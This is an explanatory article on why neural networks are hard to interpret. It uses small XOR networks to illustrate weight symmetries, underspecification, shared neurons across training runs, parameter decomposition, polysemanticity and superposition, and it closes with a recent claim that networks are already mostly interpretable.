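# Why neural networks are hard to interpret, and how this relates to their ability to adapt

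## What a neural network stores and what it means to read it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers by a long series of multiplications and additions. It might take the pixels of a photograph and output a guess at what the photograph shows, or take some text and output a guess at the next word. Programmers write the code for the arithmetic, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers in it from examples. The finished network is a fairly short piece of code plus a file of these numbers, which contains whatever the network has learned and runs to billions of entries in large systems.

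Anyone with the file can open it and see the numbers, but working out what they mean is much harder. Researchers call the attempt *interpretability*. The network is also easy to adapt, because engineers can change the numbers by running the training procedure again on new examples. The numbers are hard to interpret and easy to change for the same reason, which a very small network can illustrate.

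### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit is the *neuron*. The name goes back to McCulloch and Pitts, who in 1943 described a simplified nerve cell in terms of logic, though modern networks no longer draw on the biology, as Jurafsky and Martin (2024) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A neuron takes some input numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products, adds one further number called the *bias*, and passes the total through a simple function f:

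y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, b is the bias, and w·x means w1x1 + w2x2 and so on. The result, y, is the neuron's *activation* for that input. Once training has stopped, the weights and biases are fixed, but activations still change with the input.

The most common choice for f is probably the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero: f(z) = max(0, z). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a neuron has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87, which a ReLU leaves unchanged.

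A *layer* is a group of neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The function f must be nonlinear for the extra layers to be useful. If every neuron passed on its total unchanged, two layers would compute W2(W1x + b1) + b2, which multiplies out to a single matrix times x plus a constant, so the second layer would add nothing.

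*Training* is the search for good weights and biases, starting from small random numbers. Each round runs the network on examples with known right answers and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. It then works out how much a small change to each weight and bias would raise or lower the loss, and moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it. Training a large network takes very many rounds.

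### A network with nine numbers

The XOR function gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single neuron can compute it. If the four possible inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 are diagonally opposite each other. A single neuron can only divide the square with one straight line, so it cannot separate those two corners from the other two.

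Two hidden neurons are enough, however. Jurafsky and Martin print a solution that follows an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Call it network A:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

(Jurafsky and Martin also put a ReLU on the output, which makes no difference for inputs that are either on or off.) The whole behaviour of the network on such inputs fits in four rows:

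| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network stores six weights and three biases. In a file, with the hidden layer before the output and the weights before the biases, they are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0. A rule-based program for the same job would hold one line: "if exactly one input is on, output 1; otherwise output 0." Expert systems, which an earlier generation of AI researchers wrote and maintained by hand, were large collections of such rules. Someone who opens the rule-based program can compare its rule with what the customer wanted before running anything, while someone who opens the file of nine numbers first has to do the arithmetic and find the pattern in the results.

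Network A has only nine numbers, so it is possible to read it. The neuron h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 gives 1 only when both are. The output is therefore the count, minus two when both inputs are on. This reading is correct, but few programmers would have written the function that way. A University of Washington lecture builds XOR the way most people would, as "x1 and not x2, or x2 and not x1". Neither of those pieces exists in network A. Its hidden layer produces the same activations, (1, 0), whichever single input is on, so they don't show which one it was. A reader who looked for the two pieces would not find them, and might wrongly conclude that the network was broken.

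Jurafsky and Martin stipulated these weights, whereas real networks get theirs from training. Training can find one of the nine weights while the other eight stay fixed. If the last weight starts at −1 instead of −2, the output with both inputs on is 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0. The loss, measured as squared error, is then 1, and its slope with respect to this weight is 2 × (1 − 0) × h2 = 2. Subtracting one tenth of the slope moves the weight to −1.2, which lowers the output to 0.8 and the loss to 0.64. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and after twenty steps the weight is about −1.99. The other three input combinations don't affect this weight, since h2 is zero for all of them. The procedure used the right answers and some calculus, without the phrase "exactly one" or any other description of what the −2 is there to do.

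### Secret boxes and unreadable ones

People often call neural networks black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps proprietary. Her example of the second kind is COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in the American justice system to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. She cites evidence that the hidden model is not complicated, and reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts about as accurately.

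If that is right, publication would go most of the way towards opening COMPAS to scrutiny. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would help much less. Outsiders would learn which variables go in and what form the calculation takes, which Rudin counts as real advantages, and they could run any experiment they liked. But they would still have a billion numbers without an explanation of what they do. Some models are both secret and unreadable. According to Rudin, owners of secret models have an incentive to make them more complicated, because competitors can reverse-engineer very simple ones.

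Interpretability research mostly deals with networks whose contents are visible but not understood. Thomas Fel, who studied large vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, prefers to call such a network a "glass box". "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he told Lang (2026) in the interview *A Beautiful Puzzle*. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) similarly observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers can compute and inspect any aspect of a trained network, so in one sense they already have a complete description of it. Few researchers regard this as understanding. In November 2025, the introduction to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) said that researchers still understood very little about how networks such as large language models work.

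### Three things "understanding" can mean

If a complete description of a model does not count as understanding it, we need to say what does. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines interpretability as the ability to give the meaning of a model in terms a human can understand, but this doesn't specify what there is to understand. Lipton had already criticized this vagueness in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), where he wrote that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without settling on what the word meant. He proposed several narrower meanings. Two of them remain useful for neural networks more or less as he stated them, but we need to add another.

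**Following the calculation.** Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and step through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Network A meets this standard easily. A network with a billion weights does not, because a single pass that used each weight once would take about 32 years at one multiplication per second. Size matters more here than the type of model, and Lipton notes that an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies the standard to decision trees, limiting their depth so that a reader can hold the whole tree in view. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability with a survey, counting how often participants who were shown mathematical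 formulas picked the correct output from several choices.

**Knowing what each part does** is what Lipton calls *decomposability*. Every input, parameter and intermediate calculation should have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The same 2020 survey tested for something close to this by asking how a formula would behave as one of its variables varied over a range. Lipton was wary of such explanations even for simple models. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity as inputs. The label "effect of vaccination" would look equally natural in both cases, so an intuitive label is weak evidence that anyone understands the part.

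**Predicting and explaining behaviour on new inputs.** The four rows of network A's table fit the description "detects when exactly one input is on". If x1 is 2 and x2 is 0, only one input is on, so this description suggests an output of 1, but the network gives 2 − 2·1 = 0. When both inputs are half on, at 0.5 each, it gives 1. Someone who had worked out that the network operates on the total of its inputs would predict both outputs correctly, because for non-negative inputs the output rises until the total reaches 1 and then falls. The description fitted all the available data but was wrong about the mechanism, and only an unfamiliar input exposed the error. Fel's goal is to turn a trained model's weights into a description that is compact enough for a researcher to inspect and criticise, and that shows both what the model predicts and why.

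Lipton's list has a different entry at this point, *algorithmic transparency*, which concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even with data nobody has seen yet. Lipton judged that deep learning offers no comparable guarantee. Lillicrap and Kording hold that people currently understand networks best through their learning rules, since fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn to read those lines every year. The two positions conflict only a little, because Lipton was asking for proofs about where training ends up, while Lillicrap and Kording claim only that people can understand the training procedure. Understanding that procedure still falls short of understanding the particular network it produces.

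Someone can have one of the three kinds of understanding without the others. A person who spent 32 years on the arithmetic would have one output and might well not know why the network produced it. Conversely, people often predict what a colleague will do while knowing nothing about the colleague's brain, and Lipton remarks that humans have none of the forms of transparency on his list. For most practical purposes, people probably want to be able to predict and explain a network's behaviour on new inputs. The other two kinds of understanding matter largely because they might lead to that ability.

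### Words for reading a network, and for changing it

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as "this text is French" or, in network A, "both inputs are on". A *representation* is the pattern of activations that encodes something about the input. For example, the pair (2, 1) in the hidden layer is network A's representation of two inputs that are both on. The neuron h2 encodes only the feature "both inputs are on". Neurons in larger networks rarely encode just one feature, possibly because these networks encode more features in a layer than it has dimensions, a hypothesis called superposition.

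Researchers have two basic ways of checking a claim about what is encoded where. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (2021) describes a version called "observer models", separate networks that have to predict some property using only snapshots of another network's activations. For network A, a probe for "both inputs are on" need only check whether h2 is above one half. An *ablation* removes or replaces part of a network's activity to see what depends on it. Setting h2 to zero in network A changes the four outputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2, so only the case with both inputs on depends on h2.

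OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports doing the same on a larger scale. The researchers trained small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. In one model, they isolated a few connections that the model used to choose the right closing quotation mark for a piece of text. The model still did the task when they removed everything else, and it failed when they deleted those connections.

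*Distribution shift* occurs when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Lipton retells a medical case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was accurate for the hospital records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had then used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of it, and the pattern in the records would have stopped holding. *Fine-tuning*, a standard response to a shift, is further training of a trained network on new data.

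Suppose the customer for network A now wants a 1 whenever at least one input is on. The owner of the rule-based program has to find the rule, understand it and write a new one. The owner of the network can change one correct answer in the training examples, the one for both inputs on, and run the training procedure again. If only the last weight can change, training moves it from −2 to about −1, and h1 − h2 gives the new function. Nobody has to know what the −2 was for. OpenAI similarly says that its developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Training can easily change a network's numbers because nobody had to assign them a meaning, and for the same reason a person who opens the file finds no meaning written down, before or after the change.

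## Why a single weight has no meaning of its own

The −2 in network A, the nine-number XOR network, could have been −0.2 or −2,000 without changing the network's output for any input, if other weights changed to compensate. So the −2 can't be read on its own as a rule to subtract two when both inputs are on. A number's position in the file is just as arbitrary. Both size and position can vary because of exact symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave every output the same.

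### Reordering and rescaling

The output of network A is a sum over its two hidden neurons, so their order does not matter. Swapping h1 and h2, along with their biases and outgoing weights, changes the file from 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0 to 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0, −2, 1, 0. The eighth number changes from −2 to 1, but the network computes the same function. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) credits this permutation symmetry to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. The symmetry holds for any function f, as long as all the neurons in the layer use the same one.

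A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Two neurons have 2 orderings. For 6,144 neurons, the number of orderings has about 20,600 digits, and in a network with several hidden layers, each can be reordered separately. Comparing two files entry by entry can therefore be badly misleading. For example, both versions of network A above give the correct outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0, but averaging them number by number gives a network that outputs 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

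The second symmetry depends on a property of the ReLU: for any positive c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 therefore multiplies its activation by 10, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 cancels the change. For h2 in network A this gives:

h2 = max(0, 10x1 + 10x2 − 10)

y = h1 − 0.2·h2

With both inputs on, h2 is now 10 instead of 1, and 0.2 × 10 still subtracts 2. Each hidden neuron has its own scaling factor, so two of the nine dimensions in which network A's numbers can vary make no difference to what it does. For this reason, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) proposes treating all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and studying the resulting space instead of the space of weights.

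Rescaling is less general than reordering. It fails for the older sigmoid and tanh functions, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. It also fails for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in the language model GPT-2, because GELU(1) is about 0.84 while GELU(10) is about 10 rather than 8.4. In tanh networks, even the sign of a weight is arbitrary. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

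### A program with its variables renamed

A neural network could still be readable even though its weights are arbitrary in these ways. If someone renames the variable "total" in a program to "q7" and shuffles the order of the definitions, a programmer can still follow q7 through the code and find out that it holds a total. Rescaling resembles a change of units. A road's length is the same whether it is given as 3 kilometres or 3,000 metres.

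The reading of network A from the previous section still holds after both changes. In the rescaled version, h2 still switches on when the total of the inputs passes 1, because 10x1 + 10x2 − 10 is zero exactly where x1 + x2 − 1 is. Its incoming weight times its outgoing weight is still −2. The function determines these ratios and products, but not the separate numbers. A reader can also choose a standard scale, for example by scaling every neuron until the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1. Both versions of h2 then have incoming weights of 0.71, a bias of −0.71 and an outgoing weight of −2.83. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026), which treats the symmetries as an ambiguity to overcome, also normalizes the parameters first.

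The symmetries limit only what a reader can learn from a single weight. In a ReLU network, a reader who looks at a weight without the other weights of its neuron can learn only whether it is positive, negative or zero, and can learn nothing from its position in the file. If this were the only obstacle, interpreting a network would just require keeping track of rescaled weights and reordered neurons. But a program with renamed variables stays understandable because its author divided it into pieces with separate jobs, and training doesn't have to divide a network that way.

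### Two networks that pass the same tests

Training can also end at solutions that really are different. Call this one network B:

g1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

g2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = g1 + g2

Its file reads 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The neuron g1 responds to "x1 and not x2" and g2 to "x2 and not x1", the two pieces that network A lacks. The two networks agree on the four inputs that define the task, but not elsewhere:

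| x1 | x2 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Network A uses the sum of its inputs, and network B uses the difference between them. Reordering and rescaling can't turn one into the other, because those operations never change a network's outputs, and these two networks give different outputs for some inputs. Both have a loss of exactly zero on the four training examples, so the examples can't distinguish them, and a training run that reaches either network stops there. Which network it reaches depends on the random numbers it started from.

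Larger networks have even more room for this. A network with four hidden neurons could contain both A and B and output t times A's answer plus (1 − t) times B's. Every value of t gives the right answers on the four examples, but the output at (0.5, 0.5) is t, so the training data don't constrain that output at all.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. To detect underspecification, they kept the data and model design fixed, varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that determines the random starting weights), and compared the resulting models on "stress tests", inputs chosen to probe behaviour that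 ordinary testing misses. The half-on input is a stress test for XOR. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they found models that did equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently on stress tests.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which a model fits the training data better by learning the wrong pattern. The pneumonia model from the previous section is an example of that failure, since any model that fitted the hospital's records well would have tended to learn the same pattern. With underspecification, two identically trained models can have different faults, and one of them may have none. This makes underspecification easier to fix in principle, because the developer doesn't have to give up accuracy on the original task. Adding the half-on input to the training examples with the answer 0 would rule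 out network A and keep network B, but someone has to think of that input first.

Those experiments predate today's large language models, and later evidence suggests that size helps with at least part of the problem. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far the next-word predictions of models with different seeds differed during training. The predictions became similar early on, moved apart, and then slowly came together again. Larger models came back together faster, while the smaller ones never did. Agreement was also less reliable for rare words than for common ones. High average agreement is reassuring about typical text, but it doesn't show that the models would agree on unusual text, since A and B also agree on all their typical inputs.

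Underspecification seems at least as much a reason to try to read networks as a reason to despair of reading them, though it is sometimes taken as the latter. We can tell A from B by looking at the nine numbers, but not by looking at the four-row table.

### How much separately trained networks share

If training usually produced something like A on one run and something like B on the next, researchers would have to interpret every network from scratch. They have tested how far this is true by looking for the same neurons in different networks.

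In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran five copies of GPT-2, trained from different random seeds, on 100 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). For each neuron in one copy, they searched the other copies for the neuron whose activation was most correlated with it. Correlation ignores the order and scale of neurons, so a network whose neurons had only been reordered or rescaled would have matched perfectly. As a baseline, they repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlation, averaged across the other copies, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, a little over 1%, compared with about 4% in the small one. The neurons that passed usually had a clear interpretation.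 For example, one responds when the previous token contains a comma.

The cut-off of 0.5 is a matter of choice. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on five small GPT-2 models. At the latest checkpoint, they found that 5.7% of neurons were universal with that cut-off, 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. They also report that setting the universal neurons to zero disturbed the predictions far more than zeroing the others. If that holds up, the predictions depend heavily on a small minority of shared neurons, but the result is surprising and comes from small models, so it would be good to see it replicated on larger ones.

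Larger models have more shared neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared language models from four families, with up to about 30 billion parameters, and counted pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The count grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had hardly any matches, which suggests that the pattern comes from learning rather than the matching procedure.

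The shared neurons were also more selective in larger networks. In one test, Dravid and colleagues used a single shared neuron to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while an unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. To explain this, they propose that a network gives each of the most useful features its own neuron and packs the rest together in combinations specific to that network. If they are right, working out what an ordinary neuron does in one model usually reveals little about any particular neuron in the next.

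However, neurons may be the wrong thing to compare, because two networks could encode the same features but spread them differently over their neurons. *Embryology of a Language Model* looked at four models with different seeds and found their large-scale organization strikingly similar, apart from how one structure developed during training. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes a stronger hypothesis, that once the neurons of two well-trained networks are in matching order, the networks on the straight line between them also perform well. Networks A and B don't fit this hypothesis. The network halfway between them gives 0.75 instead of 0 when both inputs are on, whichever order B's neurons are in. But networks with only two hidden neurons are a poor test of a claim about large networks.

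### Splitting the weights into simpler pieces

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), concludes that networks don't naturally divide into neurons or layers, and that researchers need another way to divide them. One approach is to look for meaning in combinations of weights.

The four weights between the inputs and the hidden layer of network A form a two-by-two matrix with a 1 in every cell. None of these numbers means much alone, but the matrix is the product of two short lists. A "read" list, (1, 1), adds up the two inputs, and a "write" list, (1, 1), passes the total to both neurons. In network B, the read list is (1, −1), which takes the difference, and the write list is also (1, −1). A matrix that factors in this way is called *rank-one*. The factors show that A uses the total and B the difference, and they stay easy to read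 under the symmetries. For example, rescaling h2 by 10 changes A's write list to (1, 10) and leaves the read list unchanged.

Large matrices don't factor so neatly, but they can always be written as sums of rank-one pieces, in endlessly many ways. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose a method for choosing among them, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition. It works roughly as follows:

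1. The method represents each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, possibly more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact.
2. A second network examines the model's activations and gives each piece a score between 0 and 1 at every position in a text, as an estimate of how much the model needs that piece there.
3. The method shrinks the pieces and checks whether the model's output stays the same. A piece with a score of 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish, while a piece with a score of 1 has to stay whole. Some of the shrinkages are random, and others come from a search for the combination that does the most damage.
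4. Training adjusts the pieces and the scores together to keep the damage small while using as few pieces as possible for each input. A further penalty discourages pieces that many inputs need, since these may combine unrelated jobs.

The small networks show why the third step uses partial shrinkage. Suppose both inputs are on. In network B, the piece that reads the difference gets 0, so shrinking it by any amount has no effect and it should score 0. In network A, deleting the piece that reads the total also leaves the output at 0, because both hidden neurons then give 0. But halving that piece makes the total 1 and the output 1, so the piece does matter, which a test that only deleted it would miss.

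Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model they had trained, with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text. Many of the pieces have recognizable functions: one responds to forms of the verb "to be", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use hardly changed. This is some evidence that the method finds structure in the network and does not just use as many pieces as are available.

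The file is no shorter, though. Each piece consists of two lists, each with hundreds or thousands of entries, so 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the model outside its vocabulary tables. But a person has 10,000 things to label instead of 28 million, and only a couple of hundred to consider at a time.

The pieces also describe the model imperfectly. With all of them switched on, the loss is 2.72, close to the original 2.71. With only the pieces scored as needed, it rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. A longer search for harmful combinations also finds sets of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but they would like more resistance than they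 have achieved. They can trace which pieces influence which others, but they can't yet write down the algorithm that the pieces carry out together. The model is also tiny by current standards.

They also tried to change the model by hand. Six pieces in one matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, and the researchers altered the write list of one of them so that the model would complete emoticons as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, although they admit they picked a favourable example. They then made the same change with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less, so fine-tuning would have been the better choice for anyone with that many examples.

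## Why neurons do not match human concepts one to one

Even in the XOR networks, neurons don't match human concepts one to one. The concept that matters there is "exactly one input is on", and neither network has a neuron for it. In network A, picking out the right cases takes the activations of both hidden neurons, and network B splits those cases between its two neurons. A neuron still seems easier to label than a weight, because it combines many weights into a single activation. A researcher can record that activation for thousands of inputs and look for what the inputs with high activations have in common. But labeling neurons would be mostly enough to interpret a network only if each neuron responded to one concept, such as dogs or French text.

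In 1986, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called this kind of arrangement a *distributed representation*. Each thing the network encodes corresponds to a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many things. In a local representation, each thing has its own neuron. With ten neurons that are either on or off, a local representation can encode only 10 things, while a distributed one has 1,024 different patterns available. Similar things can also have similar patterns, so what a network learns about dogs partly carries over to wolves.

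Early interpretability work often focused on single neurons, and some of them matched recognizable visual concepts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers looked for other units because representations might be distributed across neurons.

### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known neuron without an obvious label is 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e) of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several things that people see as unrelated is called *polysemantic*. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions others in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice.

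Neurons in language models appeared to match human concepts less well. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to the same essay, the explanation captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemanticity in language models as widespread and as a fundamental difficulty for interpreting them neuron by neuron.

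Polysemanticity can have more than one cause. The most discussed is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to respond to several features. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons encodes "this text is French" as the activations (0.7, 0.7) and "this text contains a number" as (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. The two directions are perpendicular, so measuring the activations along each direction isolates one feature from the other.

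AlexNet, an older image network, may represent concepts across many neurons rather than in single ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared explanations based on its neurons with explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations reflected the network's function less accurately and were harder to understand. This result is evidence for distributed representation, but it doesn't require superposition, because a layer never has more principal components than neurons.

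### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in 2022 with a toy model. It takes a list of features x, squeezes the list into a smaller number of hidden values h, and then tries to reproduce the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. Each column of W is the direction in which the hidden layer stores one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives one number per feature, which measures how far h points in that feature's direction. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors in more important features more heavily.

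With five features and two hidden values, the number of features the toy model stored depended on how *sparse* they were, meaning how often each one was zero. When the features were never zero, the model stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spaced evenly around a circle like the corners of a pentagon.

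Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If every direction has length 1, an active feature adds 1 to its own reading, cos 72° = 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour, and cos 144° = −0.81 to the other two. When several features are active, these contributions add up:

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
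| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only one feature is active, its own reading is clearly the highest, and a bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU turns the other four readings into zeros. Two active neighbouring features also come out correctly. But when features 1 and 3 are active, feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is absent. The bias and the ReLU make this worse by turning the readings of features 1 and 3, both 0.19, into zeros, which leaves only feature 2 in the output. The same happens with any two features that are not neighbours, which make up five of the ten possible pairs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts in two neurons, where activating "dog" and "heart" together might look like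 "apple".

Sparsity makes these mistakes rare enough to tolerate. If each of the five features is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 8% of inputs. A network that gave features 1 and 2 a dimension each and ignored the rest would miss at least one active feature on 27% of inputs. But if all five features were always on, their directions in the pentagon would cancel exactly and every reading would be zero.

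Labeling the two hidden values separately would be confusing. The first is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. It is therefore polysemantic, responding to all five features, and which features make it positive depends only on how the pentagon happened to form during training.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for very many directions that are almost perpendicular. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. If k features are active, their overlaps with any other feature's direction have random signs and add up to a stray reading of about √(k/d). By a standard estimate, a layer representing m features in total needs a width of about 8k·ln m to keep stray readings below one half on a typical input. With a million features and ten active at a time, this comes to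 about 1,100 dimensions.

It is easier to read features correctly on typical inputs than on all inputs. Among a million features, some set of ten will have overlaps with another feature that all share the same sign, as happened with features 1 and 3 in the pentagon. By the same kind of estimate, ruling out mistakes for every set of ten requires about 11,000 dimensions, and this number grows roughly with the square of k. A layer can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, but it will then probably get some rare combinations of features wrong.

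### The claim that networks are already clean

The toy model shows that superposition can happen and that it is useful when features are sparse, but not that large networks rely on it. Cammarata, one of the researchers who reported the cat-and-car neuron, now thinks that they mostly don't. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 and revised on 30 October, he argues that he and much of the field misread the early evidence. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

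He now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. Cat faces and car fronts both have a pointed outline, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. This is better evidence than a label that fits only the original pictures, because the V-shape description also predicts how the neuron will respond to new ones. However, the 2020 report also listed cat legs, which fit the description less obviously.

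Cammarata's general explanation for neurons like this is *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron first learns to detect one thing, then related things, and it can go on to detect things related to those. In his example, a language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. Superposition would work in nearly the opposite way, putting unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

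He offers three main pieces of evidence from InceptionV1:

- The original paper on 4e:55 described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.
- Almost no neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easily interpretable.
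- He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron covers many kinds of car. In the large ones, separate neurons cover specific kinds. He didn't find that small networks folded unrelated things together.

The size comparison seems the most relevant to superposition, which a shortage of neurons is supposed to cause. But all the evidence comes from one family of image networks, and the person who judged what was "easily interpretable" had a hypothesis about the answer.

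The essay gives preliminary figures from an audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open language model. About 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

A *pole* is one of the two directions in which a neuron can be active. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but neurons in most recent language models multiply two weighted sums together, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's outgoing weights from the next layer's totals instead of adding them. The inputs that produce strongly positive activations may have little to do with those that produce strongly negative ones, so it makes sense to describe the two poles separately.

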